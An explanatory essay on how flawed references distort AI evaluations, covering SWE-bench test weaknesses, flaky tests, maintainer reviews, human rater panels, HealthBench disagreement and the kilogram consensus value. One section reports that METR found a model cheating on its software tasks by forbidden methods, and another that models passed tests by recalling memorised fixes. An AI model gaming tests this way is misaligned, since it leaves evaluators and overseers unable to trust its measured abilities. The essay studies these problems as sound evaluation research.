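A sound oracle never accepts a wrong program, and a complete one never rejects a correct program. In general, an oracle can't be both.

A small example breaks both rules. Suppose a task reads "print the median of a list of numbers". The median is the middle value of the sorted numbers, or the average of the two middle values if the count is even. Program A doesn't sort the numbers. Program B is correct and prints whole numbers without a decimal point. The task's author writes three tests that compare the printed text character by character.

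| Input | Expected text | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2, 4, 6, 8 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 9, 1, 5 (not among the tests) | 5 | 1 | 5 |

Program A passes all three tests because every list in them is already sorted. Program B fails the third because the author's own solution printed "5.0", and the task never mentioned a format. The author could repair the tests by adding an unsorted list and comparing numbers instead of text. But the task doesn't say what the program should print for an empty list, so no test could settle that. Zero and an error message are both defensible, so even this small task has some definitional uncertainty.

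A tester who has no expected output can still use a partial oracle, which catches some wrong outputs but not all. In metamorphic testing, the tester checks a known relation between several outputs. Reordering a list shouldn't change its median, for example, so if a program prints 1 for "9, 1, 5" and 9 for "1, 9, 5", at least one output is wrong. A program that always prints 7 would still pass. Swapping the order of two answers shown to an AI judge works the same way, and a judge that prefers the same answer both times can still be wrong.

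### Tests that accept wrong programs

Benchmark tests have long let some incorrect programs pass. In 2023, a project called EvalPlus showed this for HumanEval, a widely used benchmark of short Python functions, by expanding its test suite about 80-fold.

Attention has since moved to SWE-bench, whose tasks come from real software projects. The AI system receives an issue (a user's report of a bug or missing feature) and the code as it was at the time, and writes a patch, or set of code changes. It doesn't see the tests, which come from the pull request, the set of changes a human developer originally submitted to resolve the issue. Some tests fail before the fix and should pass after it, and others check that nothing else has broken. The full benchmark has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 that OpenAI selected with the help of human reviewers.

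SWE-bench judges every possible fix with tests that developers wrote to check one particular fix. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined 877 accepted patches from three AI systems. They noticed that the benchmark runs only the test files changed in the developers' pull request. When they ran all of each project's tests, 7.8 per cent of the accepted patches failed, which lowered the systems' scores by 4.5 percentage points on average.

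Wang and colleagues then had a language model write tests that would pass with the human patch and fail with the AI system's patch, or the reverse. They found such a test for 29.6 per cent of the accepted patches. One of these patches was meant to fix a bug in the mathematics library SymPy, which wrongly reported imaginary coordinates when a user created an ordinary point with automatic evaluation switched off. The AI system's patch removed the false report by skipping the check whenever evaluation was off, so points with imaginary coordinates were also accepted. The original tests missed this because they didn't include such a point.

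A difference in behaviour doesn't prove that a patch is wrong, so Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 certainly incorrect and 4 correct, but couldn't decide about the other 51, often because the issue was too vague. They estimate that about 11 per cent of all accepted patches are wrong. If the sample is representative, the undecided patches make up about another 20 per cent (51/77 × 29.6). Much of the uncertainty therefore comes from the task descriptions, and more tests wouldn't remove it unless somebody first decided what the patch should do.

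*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) went further by strengthening the tests themselves. Its program first finds the lines of code that a fix affects and generates tests for any that the existing tests miss. A language model then writes "mutants", versions of the human patch with a subtle fault that still pass the original tests. Three models vote on whether each mutant behaves differently from the human patch, and the program adds tests to catch those that do. It also loosens tests that reject harmless variations.

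The old tests had accepted 11,041 patches from 30 leading systems, and the new tests rejected 2,184 of them. The top system's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 per cent, dropping it to fifth place, while the runner-up's fell only from 77.4 to 65.4 per cent, moving it into first. Weak tests can change the ranking, unlike independent errors in an answer key, because they favour systems that often produce nearly correct patches.

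| Source of the estimate | Accepted patches examined | Method | Share judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier study summarised in *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) | 251, from SWE-Agent with GPT-4 | Manual analysis | 12.75% |
| Wang and colleagues | 877, from three systems | All of the project's own tests | 7.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | The same 877 | Generated tests and manual inspection of a sample | About 11% |
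| Yu and colleagues | 11,041, from 30 systems | Strengthened tests | 19.8% |

The highest estimate may include some correct patches. In one task from the web framework Django, a database password has to be text. The human patch converts the password to text, but 25 AI-written patches didn't and failed a new test that supplied a number. Whether that is a bug depends on whether anybody would configure a numeric password. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks before their main evaluation, found 53 with new tests that were tied to details of the human patch, and revised or removed those tests. More than a tenth of the tasks needed this repair, which suggests that it is easy to make tests too strict when strengthening them.

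Harder tasks don't necessarily have better tests. Yu and colleagues also tried to strengthen the tests for 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark on which the best system in their comparison solved only 45.9 per cent of tasks, and succeeded for about the same share.

### Tests that reject correct programs

Program B's problem is harder to notice because a rejected patch looks like an ordinary failure by the AI system. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit for such cases. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and a second team checked every problem the engineers reported.

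| Finding | Tasks | Share of the 138 | Share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require an implementation detail that the issue doesn't mention | 49 | 35.5% | 9.8% |
| Tests check extra functions that the issue doesn't describe | 26 | 18.8% | 5.2% |
| Other serious flaws | 7 | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| All flawed tasks | 82 | 59.4% | 16.4% |

In a task from the code checker Pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. This name doesn't appear in the issue, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before the tests start. A task from SymPy comes from a pull request that fixed three bugs in one function. The issue describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three.

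OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed, and unfair tests are one cause of failure, so the 59.4 per cent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks make up about 16 per cent of the 500, which is a minimum because nobody audited the other 362. Unfair tests are probably rare among those 362, since o3 could solve them consistently, but tests that are too weak may be common. Even the minimum is well above Epoch AI's estimate of 5 to 10 per cent, which was based partly on the fact that project maintainers had merged the fix for every issue. That shows that the human fix was acceptable, but not that the tests would accept another correct fix.

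These flaws remained despite careful screening. In 2024, three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks to remove exactly these kinds of problems, a process that produced the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. A reviewer who has the human patch at hand can easily find a test reasonable, because seeing the flaw requires imagining other correct patches that the test would reject.

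A model can also pass strict tests by remembering the solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. All the leading models that OpenAI examined could reproduce some of the human fixes or details of the task descriptions. When a test is unfair to anyone who hasn't seen the solution, a pass is partly evidence that the model has seen it. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

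OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro in July 2026. Its paper *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks, which were then reviewed in two ways. AI agents investigated them and a researcher made the final decisions, which identified 200 broken tasks (27.4 per cent of all public tasks). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and they identified 249 (34.1 per cent). Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed these figures, and the company has an interest in how people interpret its models' scores. The engineers reviewed only flagged tasks, so they would have missed any broken ones among the other 445.

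"Broken" includes both kinds of error. For 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, the engineers most often chose weak tests as the main problem, compared with 4.1 per cent for the agents. The scores confirm that some broken tasks are easy to pass. The best reported pass rate was 80.3 per cent. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken and 70 per cent are sound, a model with that score must have passed broken tasks making up at least 10 per cent of the benchmark, even if it passed every sound one. Removing the broken tasks could therefore raise or lower a model's score, depending on how many of them it had passed.

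### Unstable tests and faulty environments

Flaky tests sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code, perhaps because they rely on a slow network or on two processes finishing in a particular order. A patch usually has to pass every test in the suite, so the chance of rejecting a correct patch grows with the number of flaky tests. If a suite has 200 tests and each fails at random once in 2,000 runs, a correct patch will fail at least one of them in 1 − (1 − 1/2000)²⁰⁰, or 9.5 per cent, of attempts.

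Unstable tests introduce random error, which repeated runs can reveal. When Wang and colleagues found a project test that passed with the human patch but failed with an AI system's patch, they ran it 20 more times with the human patch and discarded it if the result varied. This filter catches most unstable tests but not all. A test that fails at random in 5 per cent of runs has a 36 per cent chance (0.95²⁰) of passing all 20 times, although it would affect the evaluation only if it had also failed by chance on the AI system's patch.

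Environment faults are more like a bias. OpenAI mentions that some tests in the original SWE-bench could fail depending on the operating system or the version of Python. If the grading computer has the wrong version, the test fails every time, and this consistency may make the result look trustworthy. Running the human patch on the same computer is a better check than repeating the test. If the human patch fails too, the test or the set-up is at fault. If it passes, the environment suits that patch, but a different correct patch may still rely on something that the grading computer lacks.

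### Would the maintainers merge the patch?

Even perfect tests would cover only part of what software projects want from a patch. Maintainers, who decide which changes to merge, also care whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions and will be easy to change later. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects to review patches as they normally would (METR, 2026). They reviewed 296 patches for 95 issues, written by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and 47 human-written patches that the projects had previously merged. METR didn't tell them who or what had written each patch.

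The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of the human patches, even though all of them had been accepted before. METR therefore expressed each model's merge rate as a share of this figure. For example, if the maintainers would merge 34 per cent of a model's patches, its adjusted rate is 34/68, or 50 per cent. The adjusted merge rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below the test scores (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points before the adjustment. Even after the adjustment, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

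Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the issue or broke other code, which better tests could have caught. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. These are evidence that passing the tests and being ready to merge are different properties, and they shouldn't count as test errors because the tests weren't designed to measure style. METR also stresses that the models had one attempt each, while human developers usually revise their patches after feedback, so the gap doesn't show that the models couldn't have produced acceptable patches.

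Some results depend heavily on what is measured. METR often summarises a model's ability as a 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. Both figures are rough because few of the tasks are very short or very long, but the difference is too large to ignore.

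For the main comparison, METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. It checked this on 31 failing patches for 27 issues and found one issue (3.7 per cent) where the tests had rejected a valid patch. This rate is lower than OpenAI's finding that at least 16 per cent of tasks are flawed, but the sample is too small to establish a conflict. METR did not choose the issues at random, and even if it had, the 95 per cent interval would extend to about 19 per cent. The two figures also measure different things, because a model's patch can be bad even when the task has an unfair test.

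### When a system can aim at the test

Tests are a sample of the inputs a program might receive, and the sample is informative only if nobody has fitted the program to it. A program that is wrong on 10 per cent of inputs would pass 20 randomly chosen tests with a probability of 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent, so passing all 20 is fairly good evidence against an error rate that high. But if a system writes 20 such programs with unrelated faults and runs the tests on each, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − 0.12)²⁰, or more than 90 per cent. If the system then submits a program that passed, its test results are little evidence against that error rate.

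Some AI systems pass a task by methods it forbids, and the evaluator then has to decide how to count those passes. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same set-up. The model's estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the passes obtained by cheating.

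| How METR counted cheating attempts | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is identical in all three. Counting the attempts as failures is too harsh if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly, while counting them as successes credits it with solutions it never produced. Leaving them out assumes that the model would have done about as well on those tasks as on comparable ones, and it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for estimating a long horizon. METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend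 that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models.

OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but it also says readers shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

A test suite records only whether the output matched what was expected. To decide that a pass was illegitimate, someone has to check whether the task allowed the system's method. The evaluation then depends on judgment again, so any errors in METR's detection of cheating affect the 11.3-hour figure. The figure is too high if METR missed some cheating and too low if it mistook some legitimate solutions for cheating.

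### Checking a judge of code against test results

Developers also use language models to judge code, for example when a project has few tests. They can check such a judge by giving it patches with known test results and measuring how often its verdicts match. Errors in the tests then become errors in the gold labels.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 patches, of which 700 passed the tests and 300 failed. Assume that 20 per cent of the passing patches are wrong, as Yu and colleagues found, and that 4 per cent of the failing ones are valid, roughly METR's one in 27. Then 140 wrong patches passed and 12 valid ones failed, so the tests classify 848 of the 1,000 patches correctly.

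| Judge | Agreement with the tests | Share of correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Never makes a mistake | 84.8% | 100% |
| Always predicts the test result | 100% | 84.8% |
| Accepts every patch | 70% | 57.2% |

The perfect judge appears to reject 20 per cent of correct patches because it finds 140 bugs that the tests missed. A judge that has learned to predict test results appears flawless but repeats all of the tests' mistakes. A judge that agrees with these tests on 85 per cent of patches could be right on 70 to almost 100 per cent of them. Its accuracy is highest if it disagrees with the tests only where they are wrong, and lowest if it disagrees only where they are right.

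Stronger tests would narrow the range, but in Yu and colleagues' method language models write the tests. A judge from the same model family may misunderstand a task in the same way as the model that wrote its tests, and so appear correct. Sending disagreements to human engineers helps, although their labels are uncertain too. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, the engineers and OpenAI's agents gave overlapping accounts of what was wrong with a task in 74 per cent of cases.

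Tests can still provide a good estimate of the judge's false-accept rate, because a patch that fails a fair test in a working environment is wrong. A developer could select tasks with tests that engineers have already checked for fairness, collect patches that fail repeatedly, and calculate the share that the judge accepts. The reference adds little uncertainty to this estimate, but the estimate will probably be too low for incorrect patches in general, because bugs that the tests catch are likely to be easier for the judge to spot than bugs they miss.

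## Ratified human judgments as a reference

Developers have no answer key or test suite for rubric lines such as "explains the risk clearly", so they ask people. The results are often called a "human baseline", a term that covers both people's grades of a model's answers and people's own answers to the same questions. If a doctor grades a chatbot's answer to a patient, that grade can serve as the correct one, or gold label, for a judge. The doctor's own answer to the patient can't be used as a gold label, but it shows how well people do the task, so developers can compare the chatbot's performance with it.

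A single doctor's mark is also just a reading from another instrument, with a bias of its own. It becomes a reference when a named group accepts it under a written procedure, which is called ratification here. Somebody who wants to use the mark later should be able to find out:

- who judged, and what qualified them
- what procedure they followed, including what they could see
- how they settled disagreements
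- who accepted the result
- when somebody will revise it.

When a judgment is ratified, other people know exactly what they are comparing a judge with, and they can repeat the procedure or object to it. The judgment may still be wrong. Metrologists currently rely on a ratified value for one of their most important units.

### How laboratories agree on a kilogram

Until 2019, the kilogram was defined as the mass of the international prototype, a metal cylinder kept near Paris. The new definition fixes the value of the Planck constant instead, so any laboratory with suitable equipment can realise the unit. Some use a Kibble balance, which compares the weight of an object with an electromagnetic force. Others use the X-ray crystal density method, which adds up the masses of all the atoms in a nearly perfect silicon sphere.

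The laboratories' results don't yet agree well enough. Stock and Davidson (2026) write in *Report on the Calculation of the CCM Consensus Value for the Kilogram* that measurements of the Planck constant available in 2017 differed by as much as four standard uncertainties. The international committee for mass (CCM) therefore asked national laboratories to base their calibrations on a shared consensus value. The third consensus value took effect on 1 March 2026, as the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) announced in *Third Consensus Value of the Kilogram to be Implemented from 1 March*.

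The value comes from three comparisons. In each, laboratories measured 1 kg standards with their own equipment and sent them to BIPM, which weighed them against its working standards. These working standards preserve the mass of the international prototype. Each comparison's result is a weighted mean that gives more weight to laboratories with smaller uncertainties.

| Comparison | Difference from the prototype-based value | Standard uncertainty, including drift since then |
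|---|---|---|
| 2019 | −18.8 µg | 9.0 µg |
| 2021 | −15.2 µg | 8.9 µg |
| 2024 | −10.7 µg | 6.4 µg |

The average of the three is (−18.8 − 15.2 − 10.7) ÷ 3 = −14.9 µg. The previous consensus value was −7 µg, so adopting the average would have changed it by 7.9 µg. To keep the mass scale stable, the CCM's rules allow it to limit each change to 5 µg, and after a review it chose −12 µg. The CCM now takes the prototype's mass to be 1 kg − 12 µg, and a laboratory whose values are still based on the prototype has to reduce them by 12 µg.

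The stated uncertainty also depends on a decision. The uncertainties in the table combine to √(9.0² + 8.9² + 6.4²) ÷ 3 = 4.7 µg, but the CCM had decided to use 20 µg, a typical figure for a mature realisation of the kilogram, unless the data required more. The larger figure seems prudent because the formula treats the three comparisons as independent, although many of the same laboratories took part each time. A fault in one laboratory's balance could affect all three.

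Despite these decisions, the consensus value has three things that most expert panels lack. The first is independent realisations, as the laboratories use different physical methods and document where they rely on one another. *Key comparison of kilogram realizations* (Stock, Conceição and colleagues, 2026) reports that one participant, CMS/ITRI in Chinese Taipei, took most of the properties of its silicon sphere from the German institute PTB and measured only the surface layer itself. The CMS/ITRI result didn't count towards the reference value, though for the formal reason that the institute doesn't belong to a member state.

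The kilogram also has a stated uncertainty at every stage. To take part, a laboratory needed a standard uncertainty below 200 µg and a peer-reviewed publication that broke it down in detail. Laboratories can use these figures to tell whether a disagreement is larger than expected. In 2021, the Canadian and German results were 50 µg apart, or 2.8 times their combined uncertainty. In 2024, they were 28 µg apart, or about 1.5 times their combined uncertainty.

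Finally, the CCM revises the value on a schedule, now every three years. According to the *2100 Lab Metrology Info Hour* from NIST, the US national metrology institute, American calibration laboratories can respond to a revision by recalibrating their standards, adjusting their reported values or allowing for the change in their stated uncertainty. They should all update their traceability statements. By contrast, a developer who corrects a benchmark's gold labels may leave years of published scores unchanged.

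Another difficulty is that an expert panel marking empathy may never converge, whereas physicists expect laboratories to converge on the kilogram because its definition leaves almost no room for interpretation.

### What to do when a panel splits two to one

Suppose two teachers give an essay 7 out of 10 and a third gives it 3. If a model judge gives it 6, the judge's error depends on how the developer combines the teachers' marks.

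| Rule | Reference value | Judge's error |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7 | −1 |
| Average | 5.67 | +0.33 |
| A senior teacher adjudicates and sides with the third teacher | 3 | +3 |
| Keep the full distribution | 7, 7 and 3 | No single figure |

The same judge is too strict, about right or far too lenient. A developer should therefore choose the rule before seeing the judge's scores.

A majority vote works well if there is a correct verdict and the teachers' mistakes are independent. But it ignores how far the minority was from the majority, and marks of 7, 6 and 3 have no majority. An average uses every mark, but it treats the steps on the scale as equal and can hide a dispute. Marks of 7, 7 and 3 average 5.67, and so do marks of 6, 6 and 5, where the teachers nearly agree.

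Adjudication is most useful when a grader has missed a fact. If one of three teachers gave an essay only a 3 because its main quotation is invented, a senior teacher can check the quotation and overrule the other two. If that teacher gave the 3 because they dislike the style, the reference will reflect the senior teacher's taste. Adjudicators usually review only disagreements, so a mistake that all three teachers made goes into the reference unchecked.

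Keeping the distribution preserves the disagreement, as with the nurses' shares for the empathy line. On a yes-or-no line, the distribution and the average contain the same information, since a two-to-one split is a share of 67 per cent. But three raters give only a vague idea of what a larger group would say. If 90 per cent of all qualified raters would choose "met", a panel of three splits two to one in favour 24 per cent of the time. If only half would, the panel splits that way 38 per cent of the time. None of these rules can recover what the raters never reported, such as whether they would have accepted either verdict.

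Even within one study, the rules can vary. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report by Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND, compared automated graders with human grades on four benchmarks. The last column shows GPT-4.1's average error against the reference, normalised to allow for the different scales.

| Benchmark | What people graded | How their grades became the reference | GPT-4.1's error |
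|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE | School essays | Aggregate of two or three experts | 13.4% |
| BioTAQ | Answers about biology techniques | Average of three biologists | 12.0% |
| HarmBench | Responses to harmful requests | Sum of three yes-or-no verdicts | 9.8% |
| TwistDNA | AI agents' attempts to order DNA | One of three biologists | 3.8% |

The smallest error is on TwistDNA, where only one biologist graded each attempt. The figure may be correct, but it doesn't show how much a second biologist would have disagreed with the first. On HarmBench, the score is the sum of three verdicts, so a split gives 1 or 2 out of 3. Dev and colleagues interpret these middle scores as partly harmful responses, but some may be clear cases that one rater misread, and the sum can't distinguish the two.

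Dev and colleagues treat all four references as ground truth in their calculations but warn that human graders make mistakes. They also suspect that wrong labels and ambiguous questions may keep these benchmarks from showing further improvements in the graders.

### How often experts agree

The largest body of evidence comes from medicine. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on OpenAI's medical benchmark. For each verdict, a physician judged whether a chatbot's answer met one rubric line. The physicians disagreed on 22.5 per cent of the 29,511 cases. Since 94.1 per cent of cases had exactly two raters, most of these disagreements are ties, which a majority vote can't settle.

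The physicians agreed on 77.5 per cent of cases, but much of that agreement could be due to chance. They chose "met" 77 per cent of the time, and two people who chose at random at that rate would agree on 0.77² + 0.23², or about 65 per cent, of cases. The physicians therefore achieved only a little over a third of the possible improvement on chance. HealthBench reports agreement between physicians of 55 to 75 per cent, the same range as between physicians and the grading model. This figure is probably lower than 77.5 per cent because it uses macro F1, a statistic that gives the rarer "unmet" verdicts as much weight as the "met" ones.

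Replacing a few unusually harsh or lenient physicians would hardly reduce disagreement. Differences between physicians account for 2.4 per cent of the variance in the verdicts, and differences between rubric lines account for 15.8 per cent. The other 81.8 per cent depends on the particular case or on chance. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outlying physicians, the disagreement rate changed by only 0.06 percentage points.

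The physicians disagreed on 28.0 per cent of cases where the conversation left out context or was ambiguously phrased, compared with 13.2 per cent where nothing was uncertain. They disagreed on 13.4 per cent of cases where the medicine itself was uncertain, so doctors can apparently agree on how to grade an answer even when the right treatment is unclear. Developers can reduce some disagreement by writing fuller cases, although these categories explain only about 3 per cent of the variation.

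No physician graded the same case twice, so it is also unclear how much of the disagreement reflects lasting differences of opinion. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies they had diagnosed before. For atypia, a borderline finding, they repeated their earlier diagnosis only 53 per cent of the time.

Experts in other professions disagree about as often. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is OpenAI's benchmark of professional work such as legal documents, spreadsheets and slide decks. Experts ranked unlabelled pieces of work by people and AI systems. Two experts agreed 71 per cent of the time, and an automated grader agreed with the experts 66 per cent of the time.

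The 5-point gap doesn't show that the grader is nearly as accurate as an expert. At these levels of agreement, the grader and the experts could be making quite different mistakes, and the grader's might all favour the same kind of work. Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider the grader a full substitute for experts, but it is much cheaper because an expert needed more than an hour on average for each comparison.

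### Experts compared with their own verdicts

*MoveBench* (Li, Bian and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for sports and health coaching, has an adjudicated reference. Three experts independently scored answers to 30 questions on 300 rubric criteria, and a senior expert then reviewed their disagreements. A score counts as matching the reference if it is within 0.2 points of it.

| Rater | Match with the adjudicated reference |
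|---|---|
| Three experts | 86.0%, 80.6% and 86.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.3% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 62.3% |

Claude's figure counts 20 criteria without a recorded result as failures to match. Without them, it would be 68.9 per cent.

The experts have an unfair advantage in this comparison because their own scores helped create the reference. Suppose three raters each toss a coin to decide whether a line is met. They all agree a quarter of the time, and their verdict becomes the reference. In the other cases, an adjudicator sets the reference by tossing a coin, so each rater matches it half the time. Each rater therefore matches the reference in 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5, or 62.5 per cent, of cases, while an outside judge who tosses a coin matches it in only 50 per cent. With a majority vote instead of an adjudicator, each rater would match the reference in 75 per cent of cases.

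The real experts weren't guessing, so their advantage is probably smaller than this. Li and colleagues caution that the percentages aren't independent estimates of how well the experts agree. A fairer test would compare each expert and each judge with a reference built only from the other experts' scores.

MoveBench provides much of the record that ratification requires, but the comparison with the kilogram shows what a stronger one looks like.

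| | Kilogram | MoveBench |
|---|---|---|
| Who judged | Laboratories with published methods | Three domain experts |
| Procedure | Each measures its own standards, which BIPM then compares | Each scores the same 300 criteria |
| Disagreements | Weighted means, then an average with a limit on changes | A senior expert decides |
| Who accepted the result | An international committee | The benchmark's developers |
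| Revision | A new value every three years | New questions planned every six months |

The planned updates would keep the benchmark difficult by adding questions, but old verdicts may also need review. If sports scientists change their advice on joint pain, for example, someone would have to rescore the existing answers.

### How many raters are enough

Many developers ask one to five people to rate each item. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a Google Research post, Korn and Welty (2026) conclude that reliable results often need more than ten raters per item. They built a simulator from real ratings of toxic comments, offensive language, chatbot safety and job-related tweets. They used it to vary the number of items from 100 to 50,000 and the number of raters per item from 1 to 500, and checked which combinations were enough to reliably detect a difference between two models.

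The best way to split a rating budget between items and raters depends on the measure. To estimate how often a model matches the majority, adding items helps more than adding raters. Comparing a model with the full range of opinion takes more raters per item. With the right balance, about 1,000 ratings in total can be enough. These could cover 1,000 items with one rater each or 50 items with 20 raters each.

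These results concern comparisons between models on subjective tasks. To work out how many raters a single item needs, suppose that a panel is drawn at random from a large group in which a majority would choose "met". The table shows how often the panel's majority would match the group's.

| Share of the group choosing "met" | 1 rater | 3 raters | 5 raters | 11 raters | 25 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
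| 80% | 80% | 90% | 94% | 99% | Over 99% |
| 60% | 60% | 65% | 68% | 75% | 85% |

Three raters are usually enough for an item on which most people agree, but on a contested item the majority of even 25 raters is wrong about one time in seven. A developer could therefore start with three raters per item and add more only where they disagree, although the three will agree by chance on some items that divide the larger group.

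### Errors that a larger panel won't remove

Adding raters reduces random error but doesn't correct a mistake that most of them share. Doctors who trained in the same country may all prefer the same treatment. HealthBench's physicians differ little from one another, but they could all be equally lenient. To look for a shared bias, a developer could recruit a second panel with different training, such as nurses or patients, and compare the averages.

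Incentives can also bias human judgments. Employees of the company whose system is under test may want it to do well, and contractors paid per item may learn that the quickest verdict is "met". Hiding which system wrote each answer helps with the employees' bias, but raters may still recognise the system. In GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the filenames but didn't change the answers' style or content. Grok sometimes referred to itself by name, Claude often wrote in the first person, and OpenAI's models often used em dashes.

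Raters who wrote the rubric may apply requirements they had in mind but didn't write down. A rater who wrote "states the correct dose" may have meant it to include the daily maximum, and will mark an answer without it as wrong. A judge that has only the written line may accept the answer, and the developer will record an error by the judge when the fault is in the rubric. The rubric's writer is the best person to clarify the line, but someone else should then apply the revised wording. GDPval recruited additional experts for the grading.

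Fatigue is harder to assess because none of these studies measured it directly, but the workloads make it plausible. In RAND's small trial with nonexperts, three administrative assistants each spent about five hours grading 47 essays. If raters become more lenient as they tire, the last answers get higher marks than the first, and a reference built in a fixed order will contain that drift. The remedy is to give each rater the answers in a different random order and repeat a few early ones at the end.

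Some panels are also less accurate than the system they check. In the RAND trial, GPT-4.1 was closer to the expert essay grades than the research assistants were, by 3 percentage points after allowing for differences between graders. On the biology questions, research assistants with at most introductory coursework did slightly worse than the model, but the 1.5-point difference wasn't statistically significant. Each benchmark had only three nonexperts.

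If such a panel supplied the reference, the judge's correct answers would be marked wrong wherever the panel was mistaken. If their errors are independent, a judge that is right on 95 per cent of yes-or-no items would agree only 77 per cent of the time with a panel that is right on 80 per cent. As AI systems improve, the same could happen with panels of real experts. Giving them more time, source documents and calculation tools would help more with questions of fact than with questions of judgment.

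### When raters see the judge's grades

Correcting a model's grades is faster than grading from scratch, so developers are tempted to show those grades to human raters. An experiment at TREC 2024, a series of evaluations run with the US institute NIST, suggests how much this can affect the reference. In *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) had people and GPT-4o judge whether passages cited in an answer gave full, partial or no support to its sentences.

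For 22 topics, the human raters saw only the sentence and the passage. For another 14, they also saw GPT-4o's label and could change it.

| | From scratch | Editing GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Human verdicts | 6,742 | 4,165 |
| Exact agreement with GPT-4o | 56% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4o chose "partial", human chose "none" | 15.1% | 8.5% |
| GPT-4o chose "full", human chose "none" | 5.9% | 6.3% |

Disagreements over borderline cases became much rarer, while the most extreme disagreements remained about as common. One would expect this if raters corrected obvious mistakes but accepted the model's label when unsure. However, the topics differed between the two conditions, so easier topics may explain some of the change.

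The editing would also have made GPT-4o look less lenient. If full support counts as 1, partial support as 0.5 and no support as 0, GPT-4o's average was 0.64 in the first condition and the human average was 0.53, a difference of 0.11. With editing, the averages were 0.65 and 0.56, a difference of 0.09. Part of GPT-4o's error may have carried over into the human reference, where comparing the two would not reveal it.

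A more favourable explanation is that seeing the label may have prompted people to look again and find support they had missed. Thakur and colleagues had another person carefully reassess 537 of the disagreements from scratch. For disagreements from the first condition, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51 per cent of the time and with the original rater 31 per cent. For those from the editing condition, the figures were 52 and 37 per cent. Some raters had overlooked statements in the middle or at the end of a passage, perhaps through inattention, since each topic involved about 300 verdicts.

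These percentages are good evidence that the original human labels weren't reliable enough to count every disagreement with them as an error by GPT-4o. They aren't accuracy rates, because they cover only cases where the human and the model had disagreed. They also depend on one person's verdicts.

Llama 3.1 agreed with GPT-4o on the disputed pairs even more than the independent person did, but this is much less useful evidence because the two models may tend to label pairs in similar ways. Both labelled about half of the disputed pairs "partial support".

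A developer can get some of the benefit of the judge's labels without losing the raters' independence. Raters would first record a verdict without seeing the judge's, then see it and could change their own if they gave a written reason. The first verdicts would be the reference for measuring the judge's bias, and the changes would show where the raters had been careless. To measure how much the labels influence raters, the developer could randomly assign items from the same topics to be rated with or without the labels visible.

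### Human performance as a comparison level

GDPval uses both human work and human judgments, for different purposes. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience produced the work that the AI systems had to match, and other professionals decided which piece was better. These rankings are a reference for checking the automated grader. The human work is only a level for comparison, and it may contain mistakes.

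Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the original tests, won or tied 47.6 per cent of its comparisons with human work. Ties count in the model's favour, so parity would be above 50 per cent. If two equally good professionals tied in 10 per cent of comparisons, each would win or tie 55 per cent. The result also depends on which professionals the developers hired. The same model would have scored higher against weaker professionals with work that was no better, and a client might have rejected both its work and theirs.

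METR's time horizons use human performance differently, to measure how long a task is, so errors in the human times become errors in the horizon. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times, and the other 26 relied on estimates. Measured times are hard to obtain for such tasks because each attempt means paying a specialist for at least a full day, and some specialists will fail or give up.

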